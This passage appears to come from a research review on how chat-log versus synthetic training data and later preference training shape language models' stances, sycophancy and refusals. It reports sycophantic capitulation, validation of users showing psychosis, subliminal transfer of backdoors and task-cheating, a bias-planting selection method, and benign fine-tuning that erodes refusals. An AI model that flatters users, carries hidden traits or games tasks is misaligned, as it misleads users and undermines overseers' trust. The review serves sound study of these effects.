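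Statisticians call this a confound, meaning that several possible causes vary together, so a comparison can't show which one matters. If Ai2 had used text-davinci-003 for its free chatbot, WildChat's replies might have been as opinionated as Alpaca's. If Bhatia and colleagues are right that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the datasets differ mainly because two different OpenAI models wrote the replies, and it is wrong to describe that difference as "real versus synthetic".

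Several research groups have varied either the prompts or the replies while holding the other fixed. Most measured how good the trained models were, not what values the models expressed.

### The same prompts with different responding models

For WildChat-50M, Feuer and Hegde kept WildChat's prompts and collected replies from 54 models with 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six responding models. Their nine benchmarks include MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the quality of the replies, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

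| Responding model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) | MMLU-Pro (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.86 | 41.0% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 21.1% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.23 | 24.9% | 0.31 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 6.05 | 25.1% | 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 6.05 | 13.4% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.03 | 17.3% | 0.30 |

Changing which model wrote the replies tripled the win rate on AlpacaEval but barely changed the MMLU-Pro score. The trained models seem to have picked up ways of answering more than knowledge.

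This is clearest in formatting. Feuer and Hegde counted the headings, lists and bold phrases in each model's answers to 80 turns from MT-Bench. Qwen2.5 72B used bold 741 times, and the model trained on its replies used it 808 times. For Llama 3.3 70B the counts were 406 and 331. Averaged over ten formatting features, the ratio of the trained model's count to its responding model's was 1.05 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama. (The paper's prose gives roughly these figures the other way round, but its counts confirm the ones given here.) The same average between the two trained models was 2.61, or about 1.7 without fourth-level headings, a rare feature that inflates it. Both trained models started from the same base and saw the same users' prompts, so these habits must have come from the replies.

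Skills carried over less consistently from the responding model to the trained model. Feuer and Hegde compared two responding models on six benchmarks, and the one that scored higher on a benchmark produced the stronger trained model only half the time. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports something similar for models that reason at length before they answer. With identical prompts, the strongest responding model, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest trained model, which reasoned for about as long as Kimi-K3 but not as well.

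Feuer and Hegde also found that mixing replies from several models brought no benefit, and that the mixture performed almost exactly as one would expect from its separate parts. If stances behave the same way, a model trained on WildChat would learn something like a weighted average of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's positions. No published work appears to have tested this.

An older experiment is more relevant to values. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) kept the 52,000 Alpaca prompts and had either Llama 2 7B or Mixtral 8x7B write new replies. They trained three models on each set and measured social bias, toxicity and length. These properties changed substantially even though the prompts were innocuous. One measure of bias about disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88% in Llama 2 13B after training on replies from Llama 2 7B. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six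 trained models.

However, some models became less biased after training on replies from a more biased one, so the trained models did not simply move towards the responding model. The rise in toxicity may have had little to do with the replies' content, since other researchers have seen safety training weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data. A model therefore may not copy every trait of its responding model as closely as it copies bold type. Shimabucoro and colleagues found a more straightforward effect when they used the trained models as judges. After training on another model's replies, a model agreed with it more often about which of two answers was better.

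### The same responding model with different prompts

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, ran the opposite comparison to find out whether human prompts were still worth collecting after the success of Magpie. They took the first user message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, dropped toxic conversations and duplicates, and kept 453,889 prompts. Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B each wrote a new reply to every prompt.

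These two models had also generated Magpie datasets, which allowed a fairly clean comparison. Ma and colleagues used a model's quality scores to cut their own datasets to the size of Magpie's, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each.

| Responding model | Examples | Human prompts (MT-Bench) | Magpie prompts (MT-Bench) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 | 0.68 |

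Human prompts gave better results both times, by more than the variation between repeated runs of the test. A third size-matched comparison gave 6.54 against 6.40, but the models that wrote the replies also differed.

The advantage of human prompts may not hold for every base model. OLMo 2 13B scored 6.49 when trained on the full human-prompt dataset and 6.85 when trained on a Magpie dataset with replies from Llama 3.1 70B. With human prompts, it scored higher on the first turn of the test conversations (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50), probably because Ma and colleagues' data had only single exchanges, while the Magpie set had longer conversations.

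The same study shows how much the replies matter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.15 after training on the best of the original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 6.82 after training on new ones from Llama 3.1 405B. Replacing the replies changed the score much more than replacing the prompts did, but the comparison is unfair because Llama 3.1 405B was far more capable than most of the 2023 chatbots whose replies it replaced. The full datasets with replies from Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B gave scores of 6.82 and 6.40, a gap smaller than the difference human prompts made.

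MT-Bench measures capability, so these scores can't show whether human prompts change a model's stances. A model can gain half a point by writing clearer emails while its answers about the death penalty stay the same. The scores do show that prompts affect training through the replies they elicit.

### How users shape replies they didn't write

Users influence the stances in a chat log partly through the subjects they raise. Let $q(T)$ be the share of a dataset's political prompts that concern topic $T$, and let $v_R(T)_s$ be the share of stance $s$ in the responding model's replies on that topic. The overall share of stance $s$ in the data is then

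$$\sum_T q(T)\,v_R(T)_s$$

Suppose a model gives neutral replies to 90% of prompts about abortion and 30% of prompts about labor rights. If users ask it about abortion four times as often as labor rights, 78% of its replies will be neutral. If the prompts instead come from another model that asks about labor rights four times as often as abortion, only 42% will be neutral, even though the responding model is the same. Part of the contrast between WildChat's mostly neutral items and Alpaca's mostly supportive ones could have arisen this way, because people who seek out a chatbot to argue with probably choose more divisive subjects than text-davinci-003 does when it invents exercises.

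Scoring each topic separately, as Bhatia and colleagues did with their trained models, removes this arithmetic effect but not the effect on learning. A model that sees thousands of replies about abortion and five about labor rights has much more opportunity to copy the responding model's stance on abortion.

Chatbots also adjust to the values that users express. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) measured this for Claude in *Values in the Wild*. They sampled 700,000 conversations from eight days in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on judgment than on facts. They use "value" more broadly than for a distribution of stances, to mean any normative consideration that seems to guide a reply, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice or "historical accuracy" in discussing a controversial event.

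Claude models read the conversations, listed the values that the user and Claude each expressed, and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values. "Reframing" means acknowledging the user's concern while guiding them towards another way of seeing it. In 64.3% of the conversations, the user expressed values that Claude could respond to, and the last column shows the published rates recalculated for those conversations alone.

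| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all 308,210 | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude supported the user's values about two thirds of the time when the user expressed any. Sometimes it expressed the same value, such as by stressing authenticity to a user who cared about it. This mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, 15.3% of those where it reframed them and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. Claude resisted most often when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful content.

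These findings are observational. Someone who values community building may well be asking for help with a neighborhood newsletter, and Claude would support that request whatever values the user expressed. Claude models also labeled Claude's behavior, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge could bias the labels towards helpfulness. GPT-3.5 may have adjusted to WildChat's users more or less than Claude adjusts to its own.

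Still, users' values very likely leave some trace in the replies. Alpaca's generic prompts express almost nothing for a reply to support or resist, so a chat log probably contains many more replies that accommodate users' values. A model trained on these replies could learn to support whatever the user seems to care about without adopting the users' own values. That habit would hardly show on a question that reveals no opinion. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring a user's values is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

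### Subliminal learning

Deleting the replies that display a model's leanings does not always stop another model from learning them from the remaining replies. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found a case of this, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After filtering out anything that could refer to owls, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. The new model chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior passed through number sequences in the same way.

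*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B but found almost none in Ministral 8B. For some animals, training on numbers meant to promote them made them less popular. The effect was larger for politicians, a topic closer to values, than for animals. Qwen named Trump as its favorite in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a copy told to love him. Qwen also became less likely to refuse to name a politician, so the training had weakened its neutrality as well.

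Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell number sequences written by a panda-loving model from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, so inspecting the numbers would not have helped.

Ordinary prose can transmit a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated things, such as software updates. A second model removed any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases by a model with no such instruction. The effect was small for two other animals and not significant for owls. They also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins, and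 training on those paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, a trait passed between two models only if they shared a base or were "behaviorally matched". One proposed explanation is that a network's internal links between words are partly accidental, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely. A network with different parameters would have different accidental links. The rule may have exceptions. Gisler and colleagues mention an experiment with replies to Alpaca questions in which a trait passed between different base models, although the filter had missed some hints of the trait.

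Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized and disappeared when they updated all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one run, Qwen answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only 12.9% when the test left it out. The rate before any training was 8.9%.

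Nief and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not apply to the experiments with GPT-4.1. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight more tasks, including summarization, where a love of whales transferred almost every time but a love of giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to cheat on tasks can also transfer, though this again depended heavily on the exact setup.

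Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the WildChat and Alpaca results, because Bhatia and colleagues updated all the weights and trained Llama and Qwen models on replies from OpenAI models. Imitation of visible stances is a better explanation.

How well filtering works depends more on whether the model that wrote the replies is related to the model being trained than on whether the dataset counts as real or synthetic. When the two are related, removing opinionated replies may not remove every unwanted trait. This can happen with the Magpie recipe, since developers can use a chat model's output to train the base model it came from. A company that trains its next chatbot on logs of the last one may have the same problem, and the users' prompts would not prevent it because the trait is in the replies. Removing opinionated replies is still worthwhile in both cases because it removes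 opinions the model could copy directly. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

The filter can also introduce bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, a method that transfers a bias without generating any text. A model scores existing pairs of replies by how much a biased instruction would favor the preferred reply, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs, each of which looks ordinary. Someone who lets a model choose the "best" conversations from a chat log could, in principle, do a mild version of this by accident.

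Hidden traits can sometimes be detected. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the instruction that would make a dataset most probable. Given number sequences from a cat-loving model, its method recovered an instruction describing "a profound love for cats". Given the same numbers, an older search method produced only an instruction to solve number puzzles.

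### A two-by-two experiment

To separate the effects of prompts and replies, researchers would need four datasets. Two responding models would each answer a set of real prompts and a set of generated prompts. The researchers would then train a copy of the same base model on each dataset and ask every copy the same questions about values. The datasets should have the same number of examples and contain only single exchanges, because users in real conversations wrote their later messages in response to replies that the new responding model never gave. Repeating the training several times on each dataset would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

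Suppose the neutral share on immigration came out like this:

| Invented neutral shares | Responding model A | Responding model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Real prompts** | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| **Generated prompts** | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Switching the responding model from B to A adds 0.28 with real prompts and 0.36 with generated ones, an average of 0.32. Switching from generated to real prompts adds 0.08 with A and 0.16 with B, an average of 0.12. In this example, the replies matter more than twice as much as the prompts. The effect of the responding model is also 0.08 smaller with real prompts than with generated ones, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

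Comparing WildChat with Alpaca is like comparing only the top left cell with the bottom right one, a difference of 0.44. That equals 0.32 plus 0.12, and not by coincidence. If $m$ stands for the neutral share, with $r$ and $g$ for real and generated prompts, then

$$m_{rA}-m_{gB}=\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[(m_{rA}-m_{rB})+(m_{gA}-m_{gB})\big]}_{\text{responding model}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[(m_{rA}-m_{gA})+(m_{rB}-m_{gB})\big]}_{\text{prompts}}$$

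for any four numbers. The diagonal difference is always the sum of the two average effects and says nothing about how they divide. When Bhatia and colleagues' two versions of Llama-3-3B differed by 0.37 in neutrality on immigration, the prompts could have contributed 0.30 of that or nothing. They could even have pulled the other way.

A second version of the experiment, with real and generated prompts matched by topic, would show whether any effect of the prompts comes from what people ask about or from how they ask.

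No published study seems to have run the full design for stances, although much of the material exists. WildChat-50M already has dozens of models' replies to the same real prompts. The design still needs a shared set of generated prompts for two of those models to answer. Ma and colleagues nearly ran this design for chat quality, but their two matched pairs differ in size and each Magpie set has its own prompts, so their results show only the effect of the prompts.

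The closest study on sycophancy concerns preference optimization. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had nine models reply to a fixed set of prompts, then used DPO to train 15 versions of OLMo 3 7B on different pairings of preferred and rejected models. To measure sycophancy, they asked factual questions the models could answer correctly, objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often each model gave in and abandoned its right answer. The quantity $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the preferred and rejected models themselves gave in, accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models did.

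The trained model gave in to mistaken users 35% of the time when Qwen3 32B's replies were labelled as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. Both runs used the same prompts and replies. The data contained no obvious cases of a chatbot giving in to a mistaken user, and removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect.

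Blank and colleagues also tried the same Qwen pair on prompts from another training recipe, Tülu 3, with a different starting model. The sycophancy rate again more than doubled, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts. They did not compare real prompts with generated ones. Much of the increase came from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, since ordinary SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of it.

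## Whether later preference training changes the inherited values

Preference optimization could erase the stances that a model copied from WildChat or Alpaca during SFT. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by training their fine-tuned models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that this later training rarely changes a model's values, but their results support that conclusion only on some topics.

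### How each method stays close to the SFT model

PPO looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term, the KL divergence, grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the SFT model's. $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

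Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal. The best model under it, $\pi^*$, takes the SFT model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)/\beta}$$

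Suppose an SFT model is 1,000 times more likely to write a certain neutral reply about abortion than a certain opposed one, and the opposed reply's reward is 0.5 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 148, so the neutral reply is still nearly seven times more likely than the opposed one. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor is about 22,000, so the opposed reply becomes about 22 times more likely than the neutral one.

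DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which a reply has become more or less likely since SFT. DPO minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over all the pairs in the dataset and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the SFT model, than the rejected one does.

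A larger $\beta$ should therefore keep the model closer to where it started. Bhatia and colleagues describe this correctly for PPO but reverse it for DPO, writing that smaller values increase adherence to the SFT model. They say an experiment confirmed this, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found the expected pattern. Its Mistral 7B SFT model gave the better of two replies the higher probability 43.5% of the time. DPO raised this to 49.5% with $\beta=0.1$ and to 70.4% with $\beta=0.005$, although such small values also made the models worse, and one degenerated completely. Bhatia and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$, at which DPO seldom reverses the SFT model's preferences on ordinary data.

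SimPO has no penalty for distance from the SFT model, so its models stay close to it mainly because training starts there and takes small steps. In these experiments, the step size, or learning rate, was $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, $1\times10^{-5}$ for DPO and only $5\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and SimPO. These are commonly recommended values, but differences between the methods' results could be partly due to learning rate.

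### Training on ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues used 60,908 pairs of replies from each of two popular datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored replies from several models for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, the preferences reflect judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows how the neutral share changed during SFT on WildChat and then during training on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback figures were published without the name of the starting model, but the surrounding text is about the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B.

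| Change in neutral share | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes "minimal to no value drift". That is fair for abortion, but on climate change SimPO removed almost all the neutrality that WildChat had added and raised support by 0.27, more than Alpaca raised Llama-3-3B's support on any topic. If Alpaca's change of 0.15 on immigration is evidence that SFT shapes values, then a change of 0.27 can't be minimal. They also write that DPO caused slightly more change than the other methods, but in these figures it did so only on abortion.

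They attribute the stability to a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected replies in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This makes sense for DPO, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, so the effects of whatever the two share largely cancel out. A low value gap doesn't explain the shift on climate change.

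Refusals might explain why the model became more supportive on climate change. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral items in WildChat, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% were balanced answers. A judge who values helpfulness will usually prefer an answer to a refusal. Training on UltraFeedback may therefore have taught the model to stop declining, and its answers on climate change then happened to be supportive. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it would also account for the small shift on abortion if the model's replies there were mostly balanced answers.

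### Training on opposed replies

To test the methods with a stronger signal, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5 72B answer each one twice, once instructed to strongly support a position and once to oppose it. This produced 9,453 pairs. In one version of the dataset, the supportive reply was always preferred, and in the other the labels were reversed.

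Averaged over the 11 topics, the share of the preferred stance changed as follows.

| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (Llama-3-3B) | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat (Llama-3-3B) | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The published changes for the Alpaca versions of Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B are identical in every entry, so one set must be a copy of the other, and it isn't clear which model the numbers belong to.

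DPO can override SFT. SFT had left the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B overwhelmingly neutral on abortion, but its opposition rose by 0.90 when DPO favoured replies opposing it. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as moving a model only "partway" when the preferred stance conflicts with what SFT taught, which fits Qwen3-4B (average changes of 0.44 towards support and 0.23 towards opposition) but not Llama-3-3B.

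Their explanation, that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already assigns the preferred reply a high probability, is also doubtful. In Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the gradient, the weight on a pair depends on how far the model has moved from the SFT model. At the start it hasn't moved, so every pair has the same weight. The loss also keeps falling as the gap in likelihood between the replies widens. If replies expressing opposition are preferred in every pair, $\beta$ slows the change but doesn't rule out a complete reversal.

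PPO preserved the WildChat models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues credit the KL penalty, but PPO with the same penalty moved an Alpaca model by 0.36 towards opposition, further than DPO did. A more likely reason is that PPO learns from replies the model itself writes during training. A model that nearly always declines to take sides rarely writes an opposed reply for PPO to reward, whereas an Alpaca model takes sides more often, so PPO has more such replies to reward. If this is right, neutrality inherited from a chat log is harder for PPO to change than an opinion inherited from synthetic data.

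The researchers think SimPO changes values little because the training signal fades once the preferred reply is ahead by a large enough margin. Changing the size of the margin made little difference, which they take as evidence that the method itself limits the change. A learning rate 20 times lower than DPO's would have much the same effect, but they did not test this.

### How OLMo 3's values changed during training

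The opposed replies are artificial, and developers rarely build preference data to promote one side of a debate. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a project from the MATS research program, examines a real training recipe instead. It follows OLMo 3 7B from the base model through SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its answers.

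Here, as in Huang and colleagues' study of Claude, a "value" is any consideration that guides a reply, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury". The researchers ranked 265 values using 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them. For each question, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly against to strongly in favor of each value. A judge model compared OLMo 3's reply with these samples to rate how strongly it favored each value, and the value with the higher rating won the comparison.

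A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into a score $s_i$ for each value, such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the contests between them. Because the scores come from contests, they show only whether a value rose relative to the others, not whether the model expresses it more often.

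OLMo 3's ranking of values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. It barely changed during reinforcement learning, probably because that stage rewarded only answers that a program can verify. SFT moved safety-related values up, which the researchers attribute to the safety examples that Ai2 had included. DPO then moved them back down, and the final model gave them little priority. Preference optimization therefore changed inherited values in this case, even though the dataset's developers had curated it carefully and did not intend to make the model less safe.

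One new fault was OLMo 3's tendency to validate the beliefs of users who showed signs of psychosis. To find the cause, the researchers scored each DPO example by how much it encouraged this behavior. In the highest-scoring example, the preferred response was an answer and the rejected one was a refusal, as one might expect. In the lowest-scoring example, the preferred response was a refusal. The scores can't explain why the model learned from one example and not the other.

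A related experiment shows that preference data can make a model less safe even when it favors the safer reply in each pair. The researchers used DPO to train the SFT version of OLMo 3 on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The preferred replies were often much less safe than what OLMo 3 would have written by itself, and DPO made the model more like them.

### Refusals distort the ranking

For many of the safety-related values, the most favorable sample reply is often a refusal. A model can score highly on "intellectual property rights" simply by declining a request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favorable samples that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's profile across the 265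 values may therefore reflect how readily it refuses.

The researchers built a second test from questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, and included no refusals among the sample replies. Changes in the rankings still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. This suggests that safety-related values rise and fall together, and that refusals are only part of the reason.

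The same problem affects the stance measure, which counts a refusal as neutral. If DPO makes a model refuse less, its scores for safety-related values and neutrality will both fall.

### Predicting the change from the data

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also examines whether a developer could foresee such changes before training. The method represents every training example as a direction. For SFT, the direction is the difference between the reply in the dataset and the reply the model would have given anyway. For DPO, it is the difference between the preferred and rejected replies. Each value also gets a direction, based on the sample replies for and against it. The method predicts that a value will rise in the ranking if the training examples, on average, point more towards it than towards other values.

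The researchers computed the directions from the model's internal activations, from gradients and from ordinary text embeddings. Most predictions did better than chance. Activations worked best for DPO, while embeddings worked best for SFT. On a dataset of buggy code, embeddings failed because the text has nothing obvious to do with values, but predictions from activations still correlated moderately with the real changes. A random 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the examples.

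The predictions were poor for some runs, including OLMo 3's own SFT and the harmlessness data that backfired. The researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of the success may come from predicting whether a model will become more or less likely to refuse. That is useful, but it is very different from predicting what views a model will express on a topic like immigration.

### SFT and safety in Gemini

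Evidence from commercial models more strongly supports the view that SFT matters most. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining, using the company's own data. The SFT-only and finished models had very similar scores on tests covering ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks, and behavior on 50,000 prompts from real users.

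The researchers had not expected this result, and they warn against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The test also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning influences safety. If earlier Gemini models wrote some of the SFT replies, they could have passed on habits they gained from reinforcement learning to the new models through SFT, and the responding model would again be the source.

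In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that filtering bad examples out of the SFT data is often a surprisingly poor way to remove unwanted traits. The traits it examined include negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

The Gemini and OLMo 3 results don't necessarily conflict. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed little in either model. DPO made OLMo 3 less safe, but whether a preference stage does this probably depends on its preferred replies.

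### When more fine-tuning weakens refusals

Further SFT can remove values that earlier SFT instilled, which matters to companies that fine-tune a finished chatbot on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even harmless examples can undo some of a chatbot's safety training. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass on Alpaca or on Dolly, a dataset that Databricks employees wrote by hand. They then sent each model 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's rules, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that received a 5. The figures before fine-tuning differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

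| Model | Alpaca: before | Alpaca: after | Dolly: before | Dolly: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

People wrote Dolly's replies, so the problem isn't limited to synthetic data. Adding 500 examples of refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 worked no better.

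Some datasets weaken refusals much more than others. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained seven chat models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three runs per model on each dataset. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if it complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. This happened in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 with Dolly and 15 with Code-Alpaca, a synthetic programming dataset. It happened in only three runs with the math word problems of GSM8K, all three using OLMo 2 13B, and in none with the medical exam questions of MedQA. General instructions seem riskier than narrow tasks, regardless of who wrote them.

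The evidence is mixed on whether training on math problems weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, but in Cao and colleagues' runs the same model kept refusing harmful requests. Training settings may explain the difference, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

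Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested a version of this idea with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on the original chat models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned models, including some with all their weights updated. The probes worked as well as before at the last word of the request, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But just before the reply begins, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

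The fine-tuned models still made the distinction, but it had less effect on how they started their replies. Half of the separation was gone after only 200 examples. Alpaca's habit of answering at once doesn't seem to explain the weaker refusals on its own, because GSM8K's replies also start that way and training on them leaves refusals mostly intact. Cao and colleagues leave the cause open, and their probes can't show whether the change inside the model causes the weaker refusals or just accompanies them.

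These datasets are not chat logs, which may well have the opposite effect. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports that fine-tuning the SFT version of OLMo 3 on WildChat raised its safety-related values. Training on only the half of WildChat that looked safer raised them further, despite using less data. WildChat contains real attempts to misuse a chatbot, along with refusals by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas Alpaca's household tips include few examples of refusal. But these results measure how the model ranks values, not how many harmful requests it refuses, and no published study seems to have trained the same finished chatbot on each dataset and compared the refusals.

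## Where sycophancy comes from in each kind of data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference optimization began. Sycophancy is usually attributed to preference optimization, because people like being agreed with and a model trained on their choices learns to agree. If that were the full explanation, it would matter little whether a developer used chat logs or synthetic data for SFT. The paper also scored the training datasets, which allows a rough comparison of real and synthetic sources.

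### The case against preference optimization

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first argued, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, that human preferences are probably part of the cause of sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, then examined human preference data. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one, and optimizing replies against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. Yang and colleagues complain that later papers have repeated the argument without testing it against earlier stages of training.

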